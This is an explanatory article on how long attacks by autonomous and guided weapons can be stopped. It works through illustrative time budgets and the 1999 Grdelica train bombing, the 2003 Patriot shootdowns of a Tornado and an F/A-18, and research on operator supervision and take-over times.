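# Abort windows in autonomous weapons: how long an attack can be stopped, and what speed costs

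## What is an abort window?

An abort window is the time between the decision to attack and the last moment at which a stop command can still prevent the harm. Almost any weapon has one, even if it lasts only the moment before someone pulls a trigger. Abort windows matter most for autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated them. A soldier who decides to fire a rifle can also change their mind, but an autonomous weapon makes the final selection of a target itself, so a person who wants to stop the attack has to notice that selection, disagree with it and get a command through in time.

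The US Department of Defense uses that description of an autonomous weapon. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares it with the International Committee of the Red Cross's wording and a June 2026 draft from the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons. The three differ in detail, but all require that a machine select a target without human intervention. Some weapons have done this for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that entered service in 1980, searches for, evaluates and tracks incoming threats, fires, and checks whether it has hit, without operator input during the cycle.

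### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one attack on one target, from selection to impact. It is the last part of a longer chain that soldiers call the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain", as Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

In this example, a missile battery guards an airfield in automatic mode while an operator watches the screen. The times in the table are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

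| Step | Clock | What happens | Where it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 0 s | The radar picks up an unknown object | There is no attack yet |
| Identify | 0–8 s | The system compares the object's speed, height and radio replies with stored criteria and labels it hostile | The operator can correct the label |
| Select | 10 s | The system picks this object, out of several, as its next target | The abort window opens |
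| Authorise | 10–20 s | The screen shows the choice and counts down; if the operator does nothing, the system goes ahead | The operator can cancel |
| Launch | 20 s | The missile leaves the launcher | The chance to cancel before launch ends |
| Fly | 20–40 s | The missile steers towards the object | The operator can order the missile to destroy itself, until about 37 s |
| Hit | 40 s | The warhead explodes | Too late |

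The abort window here lasts 27 seconds, from target selection at 10 seconds to the last useful destruct command at 37 seconds. With the same target, radar and operator, the window shrinks to 10 seconds if the battery fires a missile that cannot receive commands after launch.

Identifying a target and authorising an attack on it are separate acts, even when a machine does both in a moment. *AAP-06(2013)*, NATO's glossary of military terms, warns that labelling something "hostile" does not necessarily imply clearance to engage it. US doctrine adds a step between the two. *JP 3-01*, the joint publication on countering air and missile threats, defines "commit" as assigning aircraft or missile units to prepare to engage something before anyone has authorised the engagement. The order to attack is "engage", and it requires a commander who holds engagement authority. In the example's automatic mode,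 the commander has in effect authorised attacks on a whole class of objects in advance, and the countdown is the time left to decide whether to stop the attack on this one.

This makes it harder to say when the window opens. A person switched on the automatic mode, perhaps hours earlier, and somebody wrote the criteria for "hostile" before that. Sari argues that target selection is a staged process in which people and machines narrow a pool of candidates until one is left, so even an autonomous weapon does not do all the selecting. For stopping an attack, though, the window opens when the machine settles on a particular object, because before then a person can switch the system off but has no specific attack to call off.

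### Three ways of stopping

The operator at the airfield has up to three different powers, and people often run them together under the name of "human override".

The first is a veto before launch. The veto window is the part of the abort window before the system fires or releases the weapon, when a person can cancel the machine's choice. In the example it lasts from 10 to 20 seconds. A veto is the cleanest way to stop an attack because nothing has left the launcher.

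An in-flight abort means stopping, diverting or destroying a weapon between launch and impact. The weapon has to be able to receive a command and act on it, which many cannot do.

Deactivation means switching the system off so that it starts no further engagements, though weapons already fired may continue. Suppose the battery has selected six objects in a row and the operator realises, with the second missile in the air, that they are friendly aircraft. Deactivation saves the last four, but saving the second requires an in-flight abort. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, also distinguishes the two actions when it refers to the ability to "disengage or deactivate".

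A system may offer one of these without the others. Shells from a gun such as Phalanx can't be called back, so a person can stop the gun only by keeping it from firing or by ending the burst. With a fire-and-forget missile, a person picks the target and the missile homes in on it unaided, which also leaves the person nothing to do after launch. Work notes that the US Department of Defense counts these missiles as semi-autonomous because a human chose the target. That person may have had hours to reconsider before launch.

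Other weapons launch before they select a target. A loitering munition, for example, is an expendable armed drone that circles while it searches for a target, then dives on it. It has no veto window in the strict sense, because it launches before the machine has made any choice that a person could cancel. A person can stop the attack only by aborting it in flight, which requires a working link to the weapon.

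After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed such a weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but according to Work, defense officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew. A data link would have let an operator decide whether the weapon should continue, but it would also have added cost and created new vulnerabilities.

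Weapons that release other weapons also shorten the window. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, glides to a group of vehicles and scatters 40 small munitions, each of which can pick out and attack a vehicle by itself. One person releasing one bomb can therefore begin dozens of engagements. Calling off any one of them would mean contacting that munition in the last moments of its fall.

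The extreme case is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US military fielded in 1979. It held a torpedo, and once activated it could detect, classify and attack a submarine without further human oversight. The mine was designed to ignore surface ships and listen for a particular acoustic signature, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. Work judges that the risk of an unintended engagement was extremely low. This is plausible for the deep sea, where there are no civilians, but the same reasoning would not apply to a weapon that searches for vehicles to attack on a road. CAPTOR shows that a weapon can be under some control even when no one can stop its attack.

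### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described in terms of a loop, the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. In Work's description, the machine performs a task in the sequence and then waits. With a human on the loop, also called operator-supervised, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and Aegis, its counterpart on Navy ships, both have such automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle, and both can return quickly to human control. A human is out of the loop when the system selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene, as with CAPTOR after activation.

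These labels fit a stage of an engagement better than a whole weapon. A fire-and-forget missile has a human in the loop until launch and out of it afterwards. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, make a similar point about autonomy in general by separating four functions of a weapon (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), any of which may be autonomous while the others are not. "Autonomous" also has an older sense in air defence. In *JP 3-01*, a unit is in "autonomous operation" when it has lost all contact with higher command and its own human commander takes full responsibility for engagements.

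The loop vocabulary also leaves out time. An operator with ten minutes to intervene and an operator with two seconds are both "on the loop", but only the first is likely to stop an attack. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee much thought either. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the UN talks, which observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises little, if any, judgement.

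An older engineering scale addresses the abort window more directly. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, ranked automation in ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone and decides whether to report what it did. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human stops it. In the original wording, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop it; the version Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000 allows only a restricted time to veto. At level 7 the computer acts first and tells the human afterwards.

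The countdown at the airfield is level 6. The operator has the same screen and information as at level 5, but the missile launches on schedule even if the operator is distracted, confused or away from the console. At level 5, nothing would fire in those cases. The value of a veto window therefore depends on how likely someone is to use it. If the window is too short to use, the system effectively operates at level 7, even with a veto button.

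### Stop orders in air defence

Air-defence crews needed words for these differences long before weapons used machine learning. A surface-to-air missile may fly for many seconds towards an aircraft that turns out to be friendly, so an order to stop must specify what happens to the missile.

NATO's glossary defines two such orders. "Cease engagement" directs units to stop the firing sequence against a designated target, but missiles already in flight continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing, and missiles already in flight "must be prevented from intercepting, if technically possible". Both entries are dated 1 July 1983. According to a later edition (NATO, 2017), an entry's date is when the alliance agreed it or last changed it, so the distinction dates from 1983 or earlier.

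A commander might order "cease engagement" because another battery has a better shot. The target is still an enemy, so a missile already in flight can be allowed to hit it. "Hold fire" is for when the commander discovers that the target should never have been attacked. "Cease engagement" works as a veto before launch but does not affect a missile in flight, while "hold fire" adds an in-flight abort where the equipment allows one. The phrase "if technically possible" covers cases where it does not.

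American usage differs slightly. In *Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, a list of standard radio words, "hold fire" is an order to stop firing on a designated target and destroy any missiles in flight, and the definition doesn't limit this to cases where it is possible. "Cease fire", the phrase most civilians would use, has no entry in the 2013 NATO glossary. In US air defence, it has traditionally told a unit to stop firing at an aircraft but keep tracking it, and missiles already in flight may continue to intercept. Of the three orders, only "hold fire" requires the destruction of missiles in flight, though an outsider could easily assume that "cease fire" is the strongest.

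The word "abort" has a narrower meaning in a cockpit than in "abort window". *Multiservice tactical brevity code* defines it as ending an attack before weapons release, so it doesn't cover anything after launch.

None of these orders deactivates a battery. The closest equivalent is a change in what *JP 3-01* calls the weapons control status, which sets the conditions under which air-defence weapons may engage in a given area at a given time. A stricter status prevents new engagements without anyone having to name a target. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still lists weapons control status, fire control orders and air defence warnings as separate battle management tools.

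A longer abort window gives an operator more chance to catch a mistake, but it may also give the opponent more time. Air-defence crews face this trade-off too. *FM 3-01* (2020), the US Army's manual on air and missile defence, counts compressed timelines from detection to engagement among the conditions in which commanders must decide, and it describes the risk of fratricide (hitting one's own side) as ever present. In the airfield example, the ten-second countdown gives the operator a chance to notice that the object on the screen is friendly. If it is hostile and flies at 300 metres per second (again an invented figure), it comes three kilometres closer in that time.

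## How long does the window last?

The operator in the airfield example could order the missile to destroy itself until about three seconds before impact. If a civilian aircraft crossed the missile's path four seconds before impact, the operator would have about one second to see it, recognise it and press the button, and would probably be too late. An operator can use an abort window only against events that happen early enough to leave time to react before it closes, and a short calculation shows how early that is.

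### The time budget

Suppose that something changes at the target while a weapon is in flight, such as a bus turning into the road. The picture from the weapon's camera takes a moment to reach the operator, who then has to notice the bus and decide to stop. The command takes a moment to travel back. Finally, the weapon needs time to move far enough off course to miss safely (steering away is only one way to make a weapon miss, but it is the easiest to calculate). The operator can prevent the harm only if:

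time left to impact > picture delay + time to notice and decide + command delay + time to turn away

The last term comes from school physics. A weapon with a constant sideways acceleration *a* moves ½*at*² off course in *t* seconds, so it needs √(2*d*/*a*) seconds to miss by a distance *d*. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it assumes the weapon reaches full sideways acceleration at once.

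Take a weapon that flies for 25 seconds, with a delay of 1 second each way and an operator who needs 5 seconds to notice and decide. It can accelerate sideways at 30 m/s², about three times the pull of gravity, and it has to miss by 100 metres. All of these numbers are illustrative. The turn takes √(200/30), or about 2.6 seconds, and the whole budget comes to 9.6 seconds. The latest change that the operator can still answer plays out like this:

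| After launch | Before impact | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.4 s | 9.6 s | The bus turns into the road |
| 16.4 s | 8.6 s | The bus appears on the operator's screen |
| 21.4 s | 3.6 s | The operator sends the stop command |
| 22.4 s | 2.6 s | The weapon receives the command and starts to turn |
| 25.0 s | 0 s | The weapon passes 100 metres to one side |

The abort window closes at 21.4 seconds, after which it is too late to send an abort command. But the operator can respond in time only to changes in the first 15.4 seconds. If the bus comes into view during the remaining 9.6 seconds before impact, the weapon will still hit it, even if the camera shows it clearly.

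The operator's chance of preventing harm shrinks gradually. If the bus appears one second later than in the table, the weapon has 1.6 seconds to turn and ends up about 38 metres off course. That might save the bus if the warhead is small, but a late stop command isn't always better than none, because the weapon might explode in a nearby house instead.

Deciding takes more than half of the budget, which limits what better hardware can do. Doubling the sideways acceleration saves only 0.8 seconds, because turning time is inversely proportional to the square root of acceleration. A link with no delay saves 2 seconds. Even a weapon that had no link delay and could turn instantly would have a blind end of 5 seconds, assuming the operator is already watching the screen and doesn't need anyone's permission to stop the attack.

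### Slower weapons

The weapon's speed affects how long the flight lasts and how far away the weapon is when the blind end begins, but it doesn't appear in the formula. Even with a slow weapon, someone still has to notice the problem and make a decision. The table compares the weapon above with a loitering munition that has a quicker link and a gentler turn. These numbers are also illustrative.

| | Fast weapon | Loitering munition |
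| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture delay | 1 s | 0.2 s |
| Time to notice and decide | 5 s | 5 s |
| Command delay | 1 s | 0.2 s |
| Time to turn away by 100 m | 2.6 s (at 30 m/s²) | 4.5 s (at 10 m/s²) |
| Blind end | 9.6 s | 9.9 s |
| Length of flight | 25 s | 30 minutes |

The two blind ends are almost the same length because the loitering munition gains 1.6 seconds from its better link and loses 1.9 seconds in the turn. A smaller warhead would shorten the blind end, since the munition wouldn't need to miss by as much. With a safe distance of 20 metres, the turn would take 2 seconds and the blind end would fall to 7.4 seconds.

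The weapons differ mainly in how much of the flight comes before the blind end, which takes up 38% of the fast weapon's flight and about 0.5% of the loitering munition's. If a school bus parks beside the target ten minutes before the loitering munition arrives, the operator has plenty of time to call off the attack. Low speed lengthens the window but doesn't remove the blind end, so it is too late to stop either weapon when someone walks out of a doorway five seconds before impact.

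When a munition chooses its own target, the abort window can be short even if the flight is long, because the window doesn't open until the munition has chosen, perhaps at the end of a half-hour search. If the munition then dives for 12 seconds, the operator can respond only to what happens in about the first 2 seconds of the dive. If the dive lasts 8 seconds, an operator who first learns of the choice as the dive begins can't stop the attack in time.

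The time available to stop an attack also depends on how much ground the camera covers. An operator who can see far enough along the track gets some warning that a train is approaching the bridge. At 100 km/h, a train covers about 270 metres in 9.6 seconds, so the operator of the fast weapon would need to see at least that much track leading to the bridge. In 1999, a NATO aircrew attacked a bridge using a camera that apparently showed less track than that.

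### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during the Kosovo War, a NATO aircraft launched two guided weapons at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia. Both hit a passenger train. The crew chose the target and could steer the weapons towards it using a video picture, so the weapons weren't autonomous. The case tests the in-flight part of the window under fairly good conditions, because someone was already watching the screen.

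The main official account is the June 2000 final report of a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). It describes a train of five carriages travelling from Belgrade to Ristovac, near the Macedonian border. NATO targeted the bridge because it believed the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The first weapon cut the second passenger coach in half.

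Sources disagree about the time of the attack and the number of dead. The committee put the attack at about 11:40, while Vreme's *Speed Train 393 Tragedy* (1999), a report from the scene by a Belgrade news magazine, has the train passing through at 12:20. The committee counted at least 10 dead and 15 injured. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) gives at least 12 dead, and Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000) gives 20.

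The type of weapon matters more for the time available. The committee called the weapons laser-guided, but it also quoted John Hamre, the US deputy defense secretary, who said the bomb was electro-optically guided, meaning it used a camera. NATO officials refused to name the weapon or the aircraft. According to a New York Times report cited by Amnesty International, officials in Washington said that an American F-15E had fired an AGM-130, a rocket-boosted bomb. Satellite signals guide this weapon at first, and a crew member can steer it by video as it nears the target. An AGM-130 fits the rest of the evidence better than a laser-guided bomb does, since NATO's own account depends on what the crew saw on a screen.

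General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave that account at a press conference the next day. He said the aircraft launched the bomb from many miles away and the pilot never saw the bridge directly. The pilot watched the aim point on a screen of about five inches. With "less than a second to go", he saw a flash of movement, which was the train. By then the bomb was "locked" and he couldn't divert it. Clark played the video and asked reporters to stare at the aim point to see how suddenly the train appeared.

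### The speed of the video

In January 2000 Arnd Festerling, a reporter at the German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau, calculated from the train's apparent speed that the video ran too fast. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet that accused NATO of lying about the war, relayed his calculation. On the tape, the impact comes 2.3 seconds after the train clearly enters the picture. For that to be real time, the train would have had to travel at 300 km/h. If it was travelling at 100 km/h, the tape was running at three times normal speed and the crew had 6.9 seconds.

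Festerling thought 100 km/h was probably far too high for a Serbian train, and a slower train would have given the crew longer. At 70 km/h, the same footage would cover almost ten seconds. His newspaper reportedly later raised its estimate of the speed-up to 4.7 times, which would give nearly 11 seconds.

NATO confirmed that the tape was too fast, but officials gave different reasons. In CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?*, Pentagon spokesman P.J. Crowley attributed the speed to the normal conversion of gun-camera footage, and a NATO spokesman blamed a software error in the analysts' computers. Jamie Shea, another NATO spokesman, told Amnesty International that staff sped up tapes on purpose because analysts had so many to watch each day. These explanations don't account for why NATO left the fast version on its website and didn't announce the mistake after discovering it in October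 1999.

Officials insisted that the correction changed nothing, because the crew still couldn't have diverted the weapon after the train came into view. That doesn't necessarily follow. If the crew had had less than a second, no decision could have been fast enough, since the turn alone takes 2.6 seconds in the worked example. With 6.9 seconds, whether they could have diverted the weapon depends on the crew and the equipment. On the illustrative figures, a person who needs 5 seconds to notice and decide is 2.7 seconds too late, while one who needs 2 seconds takes 6.6 seconds in total and is just in time.

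The published record doesn't show which of these was closer to the truth. Clark's statement that the bomb was "locked" suggests that the crew could no longer steer it, but he didn't say when that happened. In frames from the video, the committee noticed that the aim point dropped by a couple of feet within a few seconds of impact. This may mean that the crew could still steer the weapon, though an automatic tracker could have produced the same shift.

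Who was steering the weapon was also disputed. Clark spoke only of a pilot, but an F-15E also carries a weapons systems officer, who controls the bombs. The committee called this irrelevant because either person would have been in a fast aircraft and probably busy with several tasks, including keeping it in the air. But the distinction seems relevant, because a pilot who has to fly and watch for threats will notice a train later than a colleague whose main job is to watch the screen, and noticing is part of the largest term in the time budget.

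The crew could also have gained time before launch. Amnesty International argued that the attacking aircraft, or another one, could have flown over the area to check for trains and then waited for the train to cross. A train at 100 km/h clears a 50-metre bridge in well under half a minute. Flying closer might have exposed the aircraft to Yugoslav air defences, but a crew warned before launch could have held the weapon back instead of having to divert it in its last few seconds.

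### The second weapon

After the first impact, the crew realised that they had hit the train and that the bridge was still standing. According to Clark, the pilot believed he still had to complete the mission, so he circled back and chose a new aim point at the end of the bridge farthest from where the train had come. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge by the time the second weapon got close. The train had slid forward after the first hit, and the second weapon struck it again, which Clark called "an uncanny accident".

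The crew had much longer to stop the second attack. *Keine Fragen mehr* (2000), an article in the German weekly Jungle World, puts the two hits a few minutes apart. For most of that time the crew hadn't launched the second weapon, so they could have stopped the attack by not launching it, and they knew there was a train at the bridge.

The new aim point offered little protection. The bridge was only about 50 metres long, half the safe distance in the worked example, so any point on it would have been close to the train. Smoke made it harder to see exactly where the damaged passenger carriages were, which gave the crew a reason to wait.

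Amnesty International similarly argued that the attack should have stopped before the second bomb, because by then the crew was fully aware of the train, whether or not smoke hid its exact position. In its view, the decision to continue appeared to violate the rule in Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack in such circumstances. The only defence it could see was that destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely civilian deaths, and NATO hadn't made that argument.

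### What the committee decided

The ICTY committee concluded that the bridge was a legitimate military target and that nobody had deliberately attacked the train. In the frames it examined, the cross hairs stay fixed on the bridge, and the train comes into view only after the bomb is in flight. The committee disagreed with Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical study of the footage and believed that the weapons officer had aimed at the train on purpose.

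It took Wenz's point about time more seriously, but reasoned that even on his estimate the person steering the bomb had very little time to react, "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability". It found that this person had failed to recognise the train's arrival while the first bomb was in flight, and that the evidence about that bomb didn't justify opening an investigation.

The committee's members split over whether the crew had been reckless in launching the second bomb, but they agreed that the prosecutor shouldn't investigate either attack and saw no reason to look into the responsibility of commanders. The committee was applying a threshold test, which asked whether the law was settled enough to support a prosecution and whether credible information tended to show that someone had committed a crime, so its decision wasn't an acquittal. It worked entirely from documents, didn't travel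 to Yugoslavia, and relied heavily on NATO's press statements and Wenz's studies. NATO gave only a general reply to the committee's written questions.

The same report covers an attack in which the decision to stop took much longer. On 14 April, two days after Grdelica, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo that turned out to include refugees on tractors, and killed about 70 to 75 people. The attacks began at about 11:10. The prosecutor's office concluded from Serbian television footage that at about 12:40 someone raised a doubt about the target, because Serb forces didn't usually travel in convoys of that size. An order to suspend attacks until someone had verified the target seems to have followed about 20 minutes later, at around 13:00. NATO could stop each bomb only for a short time after release, but for more than an hour and a half it could have saved lives by not dropping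 the next one.

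## How quickly can a person stop a weapon?

The worked examples so far allow an operator five seconds to notice a problem and decide to stop the attack. A distracted person may need much longer, and a person who trusts the machine may never decide to stop it. Both problems appeared during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

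### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an RAF Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The crew of a Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards the battery. The crew fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

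The main British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot computer classified missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the Army should have based the criteria on the known threat from Iraq.

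The crew could check the computer's label in only a few ways. They sent a query to the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal automatically, and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that didn't trigger a cockpit warning. The battery hadn't loaded the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft also used. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, using the word in its older air-defence sense.

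According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, without the crew having to identify it themselves. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and these soldiers believed a missile was flying at their radar. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the US investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

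Public accounts do not make clear whether a person approved this launch or merely failed to veto it. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests approval. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic".

### A minute or ten seconds?

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the operator in the Tornado case less than ten seconds between detecting the target and hitting it. That is much shorter than the inquiry's figure, and the two can't both be right, because the ten seconds would have to include the missile's flight as well as the decision.

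The inquiry has the better evidence, because its investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from British and American personnel. In a longer paper, ARI cites John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) for the shorter figure, but Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, gives no such figure there.

The ten seconds may originally have been the countdown before an automatic launch. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, cited a 2003 Army document and wrote that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a computer solution. A battery could have such a countdown even if its crew first saw the target a minute before they had to decide.

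The lesson depends on which figure is used for the time the crew had. If they had had less than ten seconds, a longer window might have been the obvious remedy. With a minute, they had time to hold fire, but little reason to doubt the screen and little to check it against.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before each launch. Batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This made human control closer to approval than to a veto, because a person now had to act before the system could attack.

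On 2 April, two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier were flying near Karbala in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference caused a Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found one of the F/A-18s instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

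US Central Command gave a different account in a summary described by the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also misidentified the jet. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, whereas Hawley thought the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

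Hawley knew the system well and took part in the Army's later assessment, but he wrote his personal account more than a decade after the event. The published military summary was written closer to the event but didn't explain how the operators had mistaken a plane for a missile. The disagreement about the order matters for design. In Hawley's version, a person could approve an attack without knowing it, because a command they understood as "prepare" made the machine fire. In Central Command's version, the approval was deliberate, and the operators treated several copies of one error as independent confirmation.

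The crew also had a chance to stop the missile after launch. According to Hawley, an Army board decided there was enough evidence to abort the engagement in flight, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened. An in-flight abort works only if someone changes their mind before the missile hits, and a director who still believed the target was a ballistic missile had no reason to.

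The Defense Science Board reviewed both shootdowns and found failures beyond the crews. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as in many earlier exercises. The links between Patriot and other air-defence systems couldn't build a shared picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

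Ding (2024) puts more weight on procurement. He argues that the Patriot malfunction came from a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and that a better organisational culture in the Army couldn't have prevented it. This is hard to prove, since the inquiry also blamed training, firing doctrine and missing equipment for the Tornado's loss. But the software determined which symbol the crew saw, and a crew that doubted the symbol would still have needed a way to check it.

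### Watching several weapons at once

A Patriot crew had only one suspicious track to deal with. An operator supervising a salvo of missiles or a group of drones has to decide which weapon to look at, and a problem with one may have to wait while the operator deals with another.

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can change targets in flight, requires people to monitor and control it on the way to its target (Jones and Guerlain, *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, 2004). In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain tested how many such missiles one person could handle. They had 42 Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly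 worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

The participants knew that new targets would appear and that their job was to assign missiles to them. Someone who has to spot an unexpected error in one of 12 attacks has a harder task, because they may get no signal that a decision is needed. The result therefore does not show that 12 is a safe limit.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built that problem into a formula. An earlier model estimated how many vehicles a person could control from two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run before it needs help, and interaction time is how long the person takes to help it. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle waits before the person attends to it:

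number of vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone can run for 60 seconds without help and each intervention takes 12 seconds. If no drone has to wait for attention, one person can handle 60/12 + 1, or six drones. If each drone waits an average of 8 seconds, the number falls to 60/(12 + 8) + 1, or four. The formula gives an upper limit on the number of drones one person can handle.

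The researchers applied the formula to a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness, meaning the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator had less to do and stepped in only when necessary, lost awareness reduced capacity by 36%.

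Cummings and Mitchell noted that an operator might take seconds to minutes to recognise a problem. That delay is much longer than the others involved in stopping a weapon. An operator who takes 30 seconds to notice a problem will be too late to stop the fast weapon in the earlier example, whose whole flight lasts 25 seconds. They also cited studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, so operators need spare time even when their average workload looks manageable.

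### Approval compared with a veto

Researchers call it "management by consent" when a machine needs a person's approval to act, and "management by exception" when it acts unless a person vetoes the action. Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared the two in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a target-acquisition task, working manually, by consent or by exception. The computer's advice was always correct for some participants and 95% correct for others, but the researchers didn't tell them which. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over manual control and management by exception.

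This is modest evidence, since the simulation involved only 12 people. A simple model explains why approval might help and where it wouldn't. Suppose the machine has chosen a wrong target. Let *a* be the chance that the operator responds before the window closes, and *b* the chance that an operator who responds recognises the mistake. Under a veto, the attack stops only if the operator responds and recognises the mistake, so it goes ahead with probability 1 − *ab*. Under approval, it goes ahead only if the operator responds and misses the mistake, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*). The percentages below are illustrative.

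| Operator | Chance of responding (*a*) | Chance of recognising the mistake (*b*) | Wrong attack goes ahead under a veto | Wrong attack goes ahead under approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive and sceptical | 90% | 80% | 28% | 18% |
| Distracted but sceptical | 50% | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Attentive but trusting | 90% | 20% | 82% | 72% |

The gap between the last two columns is always 1 − *a*, the chance that the operator doesn't respond in time. Requiring approval therefore helps a lot when the operator is distracted or the window is very short, but much less when the operator responds promptly and trusts the machine. It also means that the distracted operator would leave half of the real threats unanswered.

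In the model, *a* and *b* are the same under both arrangements, which may be wrong. Someone who has to approve each attack might pay closer attention, or might start approving attacks out of habit. A longer window should raise *a*, since more people will respond in a minute than in five seconds. It raises *b* only if the operator uses the extra time to check something, or if the picture on the screen improves while they wait, as it probably would have with the Tornado.

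### Reacting and understanding

Much of the evidence on how fast people take over from a machine comes from studies of automated driving. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the driver does something else. The car then signals the driver to take control, and researchers measure the time until the driver steers or brakes.

Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking at another task. They reacted faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment.

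On these figures, the five seconds in the earlier examples looks generous for an alert person who knows what to do, but it would be too short for many of the slower drivers. A rule based on the average would fail a large share of the people it is supposed to protect. Take-over time also measures only when drivers act, and a driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and still steer into a car they haven't seen.

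Take-over times don't measure how well a driver understands the surrounding traffic. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter studied that understanding in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on an overhead view and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own car. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

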